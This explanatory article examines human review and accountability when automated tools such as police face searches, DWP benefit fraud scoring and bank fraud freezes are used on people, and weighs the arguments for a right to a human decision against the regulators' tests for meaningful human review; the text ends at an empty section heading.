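# Human review and accountability for automated decisions in criminal justice and fraud detection

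## How automated outputs enter criminal justice and fraud decisions

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to shape the decisions that officials make about them. In criminal justice and fraud control, the software usually does a narrow task, such as comparing a face from a security camera with police photographs, estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend, or picking out a benefit claim or bank payment that resembles past frauds. The result, called an automated output, is a score, match, flag or recommendation about a particular person.

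Police forces, courts, benefit agencies and banks have very different powers, but any of them can treat an innocent person as a wrongdoer because of an automated output. That person may be arrested, refused bail, locked out of a bank account or left without rent money for a month. Lawyers, researchers and governments disagree about what that person is owed, including whether a human must make the decision. They also disagree about accountability, which is the duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Responsibility is often split between a provider, which supplies the system, and a deployer, which uses it on people.

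Much of the dispute turns on procedure: who sees the output, when, and with what other information. Two British systems make the steps concrete.

### A police face search

Under the procedure in the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), an investigator who wants to identify a burglar filmed by a doorbell camera sends a still from the footage to a specially trained operator. The operator searches for matches in the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images (photographs police take of people they detain). Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests on the search software.

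The software gives each comparison a similarity score. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes two settings that determine what the operator sees. The first is the number of top matches returned, and the second is the face-match threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on the list. With no threshold, the search produces a list even if police have never photographed the burglar. The laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 photographs, though lists in daily use may be shorter. At most one person on such a list is the burglar, so an operator who does the job well rejects nearly everyone on it.

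The results depend heavily on the threshold. The laboratory ran searches for 401 volunteers against about 180,000 photographs. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches where the database held their photograph. At a threshold of 0.9, the hit rate fell to 91.9%, but searches for people missing from the database produced no false candidates. At 0.8, false candidates appeared in 0.04% of such searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. Every false candidate is someone whose photograph is in the database, so the risk of being wrongly identified falls on those people.

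These figures cover only the software, because the laboratory tested it without operators. The test photographs were mostly of good quality, and the real database is about a hundred times larger than the one used in the test. A larger database holds more lookalikes, so the rate of false candidates could well be higher in actual use at the same threshold.

Choosing the setting for a facial recognition search is the earliest point at which someone can protect an innocent person. According to the *Summary*, the search returns the true match more than 99% of the time at the setting police use. That rate implies a setting looser than 0.9. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and that their complaint succeeded.

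The operator then compares the faces by eye. If none matches, the search ends. If one seems to match, the operator passes it to the investigating officer, who looks again and has to find something else that connects the person to the burglary. Police should make an arrest only after these steps. They are supposed to treat the match itself as intelligence, a lead to follow up, and never as evidence.

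The last check, corroborating a match, is the easiest to skip. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that a potential match needs corroboration. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes the harm a missing check can do. Sheriff's officers in Florida investigating a stolen car arrested Jalil Richardson, who lived in North Carolina, on a false match that the software had rated at 85%. He lost his job and custody of his children, and he says nobody had tried to find out whether he was in Florida.

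A suspect in England or Wales can challenge the police in court, and an independent office investigates police conduct, but the guide lists no appeal against the match itself. In practice, the suspect learns of the search only after the police have acted on it, if at all.

### A benefit claim

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, runs its check before it pays any money. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record, describes what happens to the request.

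DWP built the model from the outcomes of past advance requests. For each new request, the benefit system sends the claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the system flags the claimant for staff review if the score is above a threshold. A flag is an output that selects a person or transaction for checking, delay or investigation. In a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud*, the flag immediately stops payment while a person looks at the claim.

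An employee then reviews all the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP does not tell the employee the score or that a model made the referral, and it mixes in requests that the model rated as low risk. If the employee approves the request, the money typically arrives a day later than it would have without the flag, according to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). If the employee declines it, the claimant can ask again, and the underlying claim to Universal Credit remains open. The claimant can also appeal through the ordinary process, since DWP has no separate one for cases the model referred.

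A person can change the result when DWP sets the threshold, when the employee reviews the request, and on appeal. The Guardian's diagram shows the review outcome going back into the algorithm, so a reviewer's mistake can become training data for later scores.

A person decides every refusal, but some requests are approved without human review. DWP says that "there is always a human intervention and decision", yet the same record compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". There is a decent case for treating approvals and refusals differently, because an automatic approval harms no honest claimant. That argument does not justify the delay to flagged requests, which begins before anyone has looked at them.

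### What the person in the process does

In both examples the software is decision support, because an official uses its output but formally makes the adverse decision. If DWP refused the advance automatically whenever the score was high, the refusal would be a solely automated decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effect in which no person takes a meaningful part. An employee who clicked "decline" on every flag would add nothing to the decision. European Union and UK law therefore test for meaningful human involvement, meaning that the person really influenced the decision rather than only confirming it. *Algorithms in the Criminal Justice System* (Veale, 2019), the report of a Law Society commission, called for legislation to specify how much input is enough.

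Human review means that someone who can change the result examines the output. Reviewers override the system when they depart from its recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which leads reviewers to override too rarely. DWP hides the score from the employee, which guards against this bias. The employee may guess that a request was flagged, but the queue also contains low-risk cases, so the guess is unreliable. Police operators lack this protection because their job is to look at faces that the software has already ranked as similar.

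DWP promises human review of every flagged case before a refusal, and police procedure requires the same before officers act on a match. This review can prevent harm, but it is expensive and tempting to rush.

Review on request happens after the decision and reaches only people who ask for it. It depends on contestation, the affected person's power to learn of a decision, answer it and have it reconsidered. DWP's design weakens that power, because an employee who does not know that a model raised the case cannot tell the claimant, and a claimant who does not know can hardly argue that the model was wrong. DWP's privacy policy mentions artificial intelligence in general terms, which gives claimants little basis for an appeal.

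Staff or outsiders can also monitor the whole system by looking across thousands of outputs for patterns that no single reviewer could see. DWP found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have their request for an advance flagged, but the flags on the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. DWP said it would retrain the model. However, it counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the advance, so the measurement is only as reliable as the employees' judgment.

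Outsiders can also monitor a model. The IMA (2026), a public body that protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, examined classified material and was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. But DWP's own analysis found that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged. Both findings can be true, because other details of a claim may correlate with nationality.

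The Information Commissioner's Office's *Facial recognition in policing* describes audits of five police forces, which showed uneven compliance with data protection law. Forces must also audit 1% of their own face searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that 22 forces submitted an incomplete return or none, and that seven had not appointed an auditor, which suggests that many forces do not meet this requirement.

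### Why most flagged people can be innocent

The difficulty of a reviewer's task depends on how many of the flags are wrong, which most people guess badly. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
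| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are false positives, correct claims that the system marks as suspect. They make up about 75% of everyone flagged.

Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. The cause is the low base rate, the share of fraud among all claims. For every fraudulent claim there are 49 honest ones. The detector flags 5% of those 49, or about 2.5, and 80% of the single fraudulent one, or 0.8, which gives roughly three innocent people for each guilty one. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fraud that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags, then

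share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the base rate were 20%, only a fifth of the claimants flagged by the same detector would be innocent. If it were 0.2%, 97% of them would be. The agency in the example would have to cut its false flags from 5% of honest claims to about 1.6% for half its flags to be right. The usual measure of accuracy, the share of all claims classified correctly, doesn't show how many flags are wrong. The detector classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but one that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

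A careful reviewer in that agency would override about three flags in four. If staff instead upheld nine in ten, they would refuse at least 4,250 honest claims, and a person would have approved each refusal. The harm done by a false flag depends on what follows from it. Stopping 1,600 frauds might justify nearly 5,000 one-day delays, but it would not justify nearly 5,000 arrests.

Most of a system's alerts can be correct even when base rates are low. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites police figures from a trial of live face recognition in Western Australia. Cameras scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the share of all scans that led to an incorrect alert. For someone whom an officer has just stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were incorrect,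 which is eight in 209, or about 4%. That is over four thousand times the published rate, but still much lower than the invented agency's share of incorrect alerts.

The equivalent figure for the benefit model is not public. DWP says that flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to prove fraudulent as those in a random sample. If 2% of all requests were fraudulent, about 6% of flagged requests would be fraudulent, and if 20% were, 58% would be. In *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) reported that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. DWP will not say how widely it uses the model, so outsiders cannot work out how many honest claimants the model flagged.

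People who look at the same numbers disagree about what the flagged person is owed. Some hold that nobody should face an accusation or lose an income unless a human has decided it, however accurate the software is. Others would accept automated outputs if a reviewer with the training, time, information and authority to override them checks each one before it does harm. Still others doubt that reviewers catch enough errors, and would rely on limits to error rates, outside audits, notice and quick correction, or on a ban where those safeguards fail.

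## The case for a right to a human decision

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that people should make certain decisions even if software would be just as accurate. On this view, a state that sends a woman to prison owes her a judgment from a person who considered her case and will answer for the result, no matter how accurate software becomes.

The decisions at issue vary widely. Suppose police charge a woman with burglary. A judge decides whether to detain her before trial, in case she flees or offends again. A jury decides whether she is guilty, and if she is, a judge sets the sentence. Meanwhile, her bank's software flags one of her payments as likely fraud and freezes her account. Most of the arguments for a human decision are strongest for the verdict or the sentence and weaken as decisions become more routine. But they weaken at different points, and some still apply to the frozen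 account.

Legislators acted on the idea decades before most of the current literature existed. France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automated processing that profiled their personality. It was less strict with public agencies and private companies, which could use such a profile if it was not the sole basis for their decision. Article 15 of the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive then gave people a right not to face a significant decision based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The right had exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The directive did not cover the state's work in criminal law, so it could help someone against a bank but not against a criminal court, which was nearly the reverse of the French law, which was strictest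 with courts. The legal scholar Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, identifies the directive as the predecessor of the GDPR, the EU's 2016 data protection law, which now contains the right in Article 22.

### Respect for the person judged

Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, gives a detailed version of the argument from respect. He considers software that replaces appeal judges rather than helping them. He starts from what he calls rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's impulses, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide. Clear and stable laws respect that ability because people can take them into account when they plan. But such laws are little use if officials ignore them.

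1. A court should treat the people it judges as agents who can understand and act on reasons.
2. To do so, it must reach its decision because of the law and the facts, explain it in those terms, and have someone answer for it.
3. Software can reach the right result, but it cannot commit itself to the law or answer for a decision.
4. A court that hands the decision to software therefore fails to respect the person, even if the result is correct.

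Tasioulas illustrates what counts as a proper explanation with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. Its answers may have been mostly right, but snow is no reason to call an animal a wolf. Similarly, Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcome of American patent cases, uses details such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court used it to decide cases, a litigant could lose for reasons that have nothing to do with patent law. Having a second program write a proper legal opinion afterwards would not help, because the opinion would have played no part in the decision.

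Eugene Volokh, an American legal scholar, rejects the second premise. He would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as a human judge's do, because in his view only the result matters. Tasioulas replies that people reasonably care how others reach decisions about them. Most people would want to choose their own partner even if a government data analyst would choose better, and litigants may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. This is weak evidence, because Dhami herself favours algorithmic sentencing and a preference for a human judge does not show that the state has a duty to provide one.

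The reply shows that process can matter but, as Tasioulas admits, not how much. Suppose judges wrongly convicted 20 defendants in every 1,000 and software wrongly convicted ten. Keeping the judges for the sake of a better process would then put ten more innocent people in prison for every 1,000 defendants. The argument is much easier to accept if judges and software are equally accurate, because keeping the judges would not add wrongful convictions.

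Defenders of automation can also point out that a human is always responsible for the software, because somebody designed it and somebody chose to use it. Tasioulas agrees. His complaint is about who can explain a particular decision to the person it affects. A minister who bought the system can defend its general record to the public, but only someone who judged the woman's case can tell her why they disbelieved her alibi.

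Automation might well damage the standing of judges, but a right that belongs to the accused has to rest on her own dignity. Officials often find algorithms dehumanising, according to *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that Tasioulas discusses. Tamez and Symons distinguish the dignity of judicial office, which can decline, from the dignity that every human being has, which nobody can diminish.

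At trial and sentencing, a court applies public rules to what someone did, which is the kind of decision Tasioulas has in mind. Pretrial detention depends partly on a forecast. A statistical estimate is relevant to how likely the woman is to flee, so the point about wolves and snow loses some force, although a judge still has to decide how much risk justifies jailing someone who may be innocent. The bank's decision is even less like the kind Tasioulas has in mind. No published rule told her how to avoid resembling a fraudster, so she cannot complain that the bank failed to apply one. The bank should give her a reason, but an accurate automatic message that the payee's account had received stolen money would tell her most of what she needs to know.

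### A hearing from someone who can change their mind

Someone who stands to lose her liberty or her money should be able to put her case to whoever decides. This is pointless unless the listener can understand her and change the decision because of what she says. If software can do neither, a person has to decide. Tasioulas illustrates this with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes without explaining or listening. The doctor who treats free citizens questions the patient, explains the illness and begins treatment only with consent, and a trial should resemble that consultation.

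A fraud score with fixed inputs cannot take account of an explanation that fits none of them, but a language model can read a letter from the woman, answer each point and change its recommendation. Tasioulas would ask whether the reasons in its answer had produced the decision or were added afterwards. The same question applies to judges. Langford, in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020), points out that bias, custom, laziness and error also shape official decisions out of sight. The argument from hearing therefore needs something beyond comprehension, most likely responsibility. A judge who ignores what the woman told him has wronged her and has to answer for it.

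Overworked officials are a bigger problem for this argument, because they often give neither a hearing nor reasons, and Plato's bad doctor was also human. Langford warns critics of automation not to romanticise the humane state, and Tasioulas himself notes backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A defendant in such a backlog may wait years and then get only a few minutes with a judge.

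Supporters of a right to a human decision can reply that a hurried official violates it too. They are correct, but this makes the right expensive, because a government has to pay for officials' time and attention, not just their signatures. If it will not pay, a slow and careless human decision could leave people worse off than a quick automated one with a good appeal process.

A hearing matters a great deal at trial, where a defendant may need to explain where she was on the night of a burglary, and at sentencing, where she may want to express remorse. It also matters in decisions about detention, because a risk score may omit the sister who has offered her a room. When a bank freezes an account over suspected fraud, the hearing has to come afterwards. Fraudsters move money quickly, so a bank that waited to hear from its customer would often be too late, whether a person or a program made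 the decision. The customer needs to be able to reach someone the same day who has the power to unfreeze the account.

### Blame

A narrower argument, which may be the best one for human verdicts, rests on blame. A guilty verdict records that the woman probably took the jewellery, but it also condemns her on behalf of the community. Only a responsible agent can blame someone, because blaming people means holding them to a standard one accepts for oneself. Software accepts no standards, so it cannot condemn her, though it can estimate her guilt. Tasioulas comes close to this argument when he draws on the philosopher Antony Duff and his colleagues, who value the criminal trial for calling people to account as well as for finding out who is guilty.

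One objection to requiring a human decision is that the state blames the defendant, whoever or whatever reaches the verdict. A court clerk can read out a verdict that twelve jurors reached, so perhaps a judge could read out one that software reached. But in the clerk's case, twelve people have concluded that the defendant is guilty. If nobody has, the state condemns her without anyone having judged that she deserves it.

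A judge who studied the software's analysis, tested it and came to agree with it could still sincerely blame the defendant. The argument therefore rules out machine verdicts that nobody has examined, but it allows a wide range of decision support.

The argument extends to sentencing, because the length of a sentence also expresses how seriously the community takes the offence. It does not cover pretrial detention, since a defendant awaiting trial is legally innocent and a judge who used detention to condemn her would be misusing it. It also does not cover a bank's decision to block a card, because a bank has no authority to condemn anyone. The woman may well feel accused when her card stops working, which is a good reason for the bank to word its message carefully, but a program could send that message.

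### Judges who could stand in the accused's place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) base their defence of human judgment on the relationship between the judge and the defendant. A common defence is that people catch errors that machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect that advantage to shrink and want a defence that would hold without it.

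1. In a democracy, citizens are equals who govern themselves.
2. Equality of this kind requires that anyone who imposes a decision could in turn be on the receiving end of one.
3. Software cannot go to prison or lose its home.
4. Software should therefore not sit in judgment on citizens, even if it would do so more accurately.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call the requirement in the second premise role-reversibility. They suggest, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors live under the same criminal law as the defendant and could one day be tried under it themselves, and this awareness is supposed to affect how they judge. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson consider this one of the best reasons to keep juries, but they do not claim that juries arose because of it.

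Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role-reversibility is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, being subject to the law themselves may stop human judges from being callous, but engineers might build software that isn't callous to begin with. Role-reversibility would then be essential for human judges but irrelevant for AI ones. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes people merciful, an end they think no machine can achieve.

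Even among humans, the exchange of roles can be rather theoretical. A well-paid judge is subject to the law of burglary but is unlikely ever to stand trial for it. A jury from the whole community comes closer to the ideal, so the argument supports a jury's verdict better than a professional judge's sentence or detention order. The argument has little force for a bank's fraud department, even though the employee who reviews frozen accounts could have her own account frozen. It depends on a connection to self-government, and citizens do not govern themselves through a bank.

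### Mercy and the unforeseen case

Mercy spares people some of the punishment they deserve as a matter of justice. In a lecture summarised in UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy is much harder to automate than justice because legal rules cannot fully explain it. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez go further and call mercy impossible to automate even in principle. The argument is that a humane legal system needs human judges because it needs mercy, no rule can settle in advance when to show mercy, and software can only follow rules, whether programmers wrote them or the software learned them from past cases.

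*Mercy in Context* describes a defendant who faces a mandatory fifty-year sentence for premeditated murder. Hoping for a shorter sentence, her lawyer points out that she earned a medal in the military. People who believe in mercy think a judge who refused to listen would ignore a morally important fact.

A legislature could add medals to the sentencing rules. Tasioulas observes that rules can already contain some mercy, for example when they treat repentance as a ground for leniency, and software can take into account whatever the rules list. But the next defendant will have a different story. This objection works well against a fixed list of factors, but it is less convincing against a system that can read an unfamiliar story and compare it with thousands of others. The claim that mercy is impossible to automate in principle then needs another basis, perhaps the idea that only a being who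 could suffer a punishment can mercifully decide not to impose it.

Discretion to be lenient also lets a judge favour some people over others. Tasioulas recounts a study of American asylum judges who received their cases at random. One admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Those judges were supposed to apply a legal test, and decisions about mercy have even less to keep them consistent. He argues that departing from a rule is not arbitrary if there are good reasons to depart from it and officials reliably recognise them, but the asylum figures suggest that officials often don't.

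Kant doubted that such reasons exist in criminal law, and thought that sparing offenders was, with narrow exceptions, the highest injustice. *Critical Mercy in Criminal Law* (2023) offers a partial answer by distinguishing compassion for someone who deserves her punishment from "critical mercy", which means treating a person justly when an unjust rule requires something harsher. Kant's objection does not apply to critical mercy, because the harsh sentence would be the injustice. Software that follows rules exactly would also do the most damage in these cases, because it would apply the unjust rule every time.

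Mercy is relevant mainly to sentencing. A verdict is supposed to depend on what the defendant did, and before trial a court has nothing to forgive. A bank customer with a frozen account doesn't need forgiveness either.

The need for exceptions applies much more widely. Lawyers use the term equity for departing from a rule when applying it would cause an injustice that its makers did not foresee. A customer who suddenly sends her savings abroad looks like the victim of a fraud, but she may be paying for her father's funeral. Systems that handle millions of people process unusual cases every day, so the argument for having a person available is just as strong for routine decisions. But a person doesn't have to decide every case. A bank could have its staff review only the cases of customers who say something unusual has happened.

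### The human rights argument

A human right would turn these moral reasons into a claim that people could make against their governments. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) tests the proposed right against the justifications given when international law recognised new human rights in the past. In outline, the case is that human rights protect basic interests, that the law should expand when a new threat to those interests appears, and that automated decisions are such a threat. In a white paper, Shany points to the opacity of some AI systems as a reason to ask whether existing human rights norms need revision. In AI2050's *Community Perspective* interview, Tasioulas also counts the right to a human decision among the new human rights that technology may require.

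Shany notes in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI refers to human dignity, individual autonomy and oversight. These commitments are too broad to settle whether a person must make a particular decision.

However, existing rights may be enough. The right to a fair trial clearly applies to the verdict and sentence, and the right to liberty to detention. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go?*, asks whether there are limits to how far lawyers can stretch existing treaties to cover digital rights. A new right adds little if the treaties stretch easily. Otherwise, the bank customer has the most to gain from one, because guarantees designed for courts fit her case worst.

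Langford questions the focus on humans and argues that lawyers should minimise danger whether a machine or a person causes it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq's critique of the right rests on a similar comparison between machines and people. Anyone who accepts the arguments from respect or blame will answer that a court owes the accused more than accuracy. That answer is much less persuasive for a bank customer, who mainly wants the bank to make the right decision.

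Tasioulas concedes that announcing a right is easier than specifying its content. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2025) proposes one version, in which people could opt out of fully automated decisions "when important issues are at stake". An opt-out has an advantage over a ban, because a defendant who fears a prejudiced judge or a long wait could still choose the software. But it fits poorly with the arguments from blame and democratic equality. If the community has its own reasons for wanting any condemnation of its members to come from a person, an individual defendant cannot waive them. People also cannot opt out of a system they don't know about, and the British benefit claimants whose requests are flagged by DWP's fraud model do not know about it.

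Much then depends on which issues are important. Langford notes that Norway was already using fully automated decisions to calculate housing benefits in 1972, and few people would insist that a caseworker do the calculation. The importance of a frozen bank account is harder to judge. If the bank restores it within an hour, an explanation and an apology may be enough. If it stays frozen until the rent is overdue, the woman may lose more than a court would have fined her for a minor offence, and she has a strong claim to speak to someone who can unfreeze it.

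## The case for qualified human review of machine outputs

Many regulators would let software score and sort people, provided a qualified person checks any output that could do serious harm. Supporters of this review mainly want to prevent errors, whereas many defenders of a right to a human decision would want that right even if it prevented none. The case for review is therefore easier to test, and it fails if reviewers catch too few errors to justify their time.

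### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer can find out facts that are missing from the software's data. An employee looking at a flagged benefit claim can phone the claimant and learn that the second adult at her address is her sister, not an undeclared partner. The software may have flagged her claim because similar claims are often fraudulent, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that a pattern which holds for much of the population may not hold for an individual.

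A reviewer can also spot absurd results, such as a face match with a man who was in prison on the night of the burglary. Designers could in principle program the software to refer cases it can't handle to a person. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official when income records conflict with the claimant's declaration. But the EDPS warns that systems often can't assess their own limits reliably, so reviewers can't safely wait for the software to alert them. Looking for absurd results also catches only the obvious errors, and most false fraud flags look plausible because the software flags cases that resemble fraud.

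Reviewers may also stop one fault from repeating across thousands of cases. An automated error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people, as the ICO points out, whereas a careless caseworker mishandles only her own cases. A reviewer might notice that every flag in her queue involves the same employer, but clearing those flags does nothing for claimants in other queues. If fifty reviewers share 1,000 faulty flags, each handles only twenty among many other cases and may miss the pattern. Somebody therefore has to collect what reviewers notice and be able to halt the system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes letting reviewers halt it themselves, with no risk of reprisal.

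The EDPS does not think human review can make up for a bad system. In its checklist for EU institutions, it argues that nobody should deploy a system if people must frequently intervene to prevent harm. Read strictly, that would rule out the hypothetical fraud detector whose flags are wrong three times in four. This seems too strict if the detector only chooses which claims an official looks at and honest claimants barely notice, but right if the agency stops their payments during the review.

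### What makes a reviewer qualified

A qualified reviewer needs subject knowledge, training in the system's limits, access to the evidence, time, authority to override the output, and independence from anyone who benefits when the reviewer agrees with it. An auditor can often tell from an organisation's records which of these are missing.

Someone who reviews benefit claims should know how claimants live, for example that seasonal workers' earnings fluctuate and that families in temporary housing often change address. The EDPS suggests that organisations keep an up-to-date list of the competences each reviewing role requires. Reviewers without subject knowledge tend to have little to add, so their written reasons may just repeat the wording of the flag. Appeal panels may also keep reversing their decisions on points that a specialist would have caught.

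An experienced investigator may not know where a particular model goes wrong. In the Basque Country, police and later judges used a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence. According to the EDPS, these users reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output, and some followed it uncritically. Training also goes out of date, because a software update can change which cases the system gets wrong. Auditors can compare the dates of the reviewers' training with the date of the current version. They can also check whether reviewers override the system more often for groups on which it is known to perform badly. If reviewers don't, the training probably hasn't worked.

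A benefit reviewer who sees only a score of 87 and the words "unusual income pattern" can do little except agree. In draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO tells organisations to give reviewers all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, and to make them consider any evidence the affected person supplies. An explanation of the output cannot replace this information. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The benefit reviewer therefore needs the payslips as well as an explanation of why the software flagged them, and the organisation can check the access log to see whether she opened them before closing the case.

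Lack of time is the easiest failing to detect, because most case systems record when a reviewer opens and closes a file. Auditors should worry if reviewers close long files in under a minute, or if reviews get shorter whenever the queue gets longer. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The EDPS points out that a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

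Reviewers with formal authority to override a machine's output may have little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. Such pressure could produce an override rate near zero in one office and a much higher rate in another with similar clients. Organisations can also discourage overrides through the design of their forms, for example by requiring one click to agree but a written justification and a manager's signature to override.

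Independence is the hardest condition to meet, because most reviewers work for the organisation that uses the software. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, ran from 2016 to 2019. According to the EDPS, its managers set targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review. The EDPS also describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a DWP estimate that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. A department that has promised savings has a reason to want reviewers to uphold the software's flags.

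An organisation can't make its own employees fully independent, but it can stop their pay, promotion and targets from depending on agreement with the software. Auditors should look for bonuses based on how many flags are upheld and override rates that fall as a savings deadline approaches. They should also look for targets that reward closing cases quickly, since these encourage employees to choose whichever answer takes less work.

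### The regulators' tests

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 explains what meaningful human involvement requires. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it sets out five criteria for the person involved, who should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
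- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision, so checking a sample does not add human involvement to the rest. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement either. The ICO also wants a record of how the person took part. It took comments on the draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. In mid-June, the ICO still described the guidance as a draft on its page *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The guidance doesn't cover the police when they process data for law enforcement, which is subject to separate provisions.

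The ICO's guidance covers banks, and one of its examples is an automated freeze on an account over suspected fraud, which the ICO accepts can be a significant decision. If nobody reviews the case before the freeze, the customer can ask for a review afterwards. The ICO calls this "human intervention" to distinguish it from human involvement in the original decision. The bank must act on the request without undue delay and within a month, or three months for a complex case. A review that took that long would be of little use to a customer who needed the money for that week's rent.

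In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO shows how the test works when a manager approves each outcome. Most of the employers it dealt with believed their scoring tools only supported decisions, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In its example, a manager studies the candidates a tool has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. In a fraud team, the equivalent would be a reviewer who studies the middling scores and confirms the highest ones after only a glance.

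The recruitment findings are a reason to distrust what organisations report about their own reviewers. In a government survey quoted by the ICO, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Organisations also have a legal incentive to exaggerate human involvement, because decisions with meaningful human involvement fall outside the rules on solely automated decisions.

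The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced its own practical guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The authority uses the term "meaningful human intervention" for what UK law calls meaningful involvement. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), refers to both the GDPR and the EU's law enforcement directive, so it is relevant to police as well as to banks and benefit agencies.

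The Dutch authority has also directly addressed fraud flags, in its advice on automated risk selection, where software picks the people whom officials will examine (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). Under this advice, agencies may use such software without a specific law if they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically. A person must then meaningfully assess whether the selection should have consequences for the individual. The authority repeated the conditions on discrimination in a letter asking the Dutch Tax Administration for a plan.

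The authority is right to require a separate check for discrimination. If officials examine one group far more often than another, a reviewer can't undo that by clearing every false flag. The EDPS similarly argues that software that picks out people for arrest and search can harm them before any reviewer has the chance to release them.

The EDPS, which disclaims any legal interpretation, calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it says that effective oversight requires a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the agency to override, and "fitting intentions", which roughly means wanting to protect the people affected. A well-trained reviewer who has enough time and full authority, and who reads every file carefully, could meet all of the ICO's criteria and still get most cases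 wrong. She would not meet the EDPS's definition, which suits the case for review better because the point of review is to prevent errors. The definition is harder to apply, however, because someone has to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

### What review achieves, and what it costs

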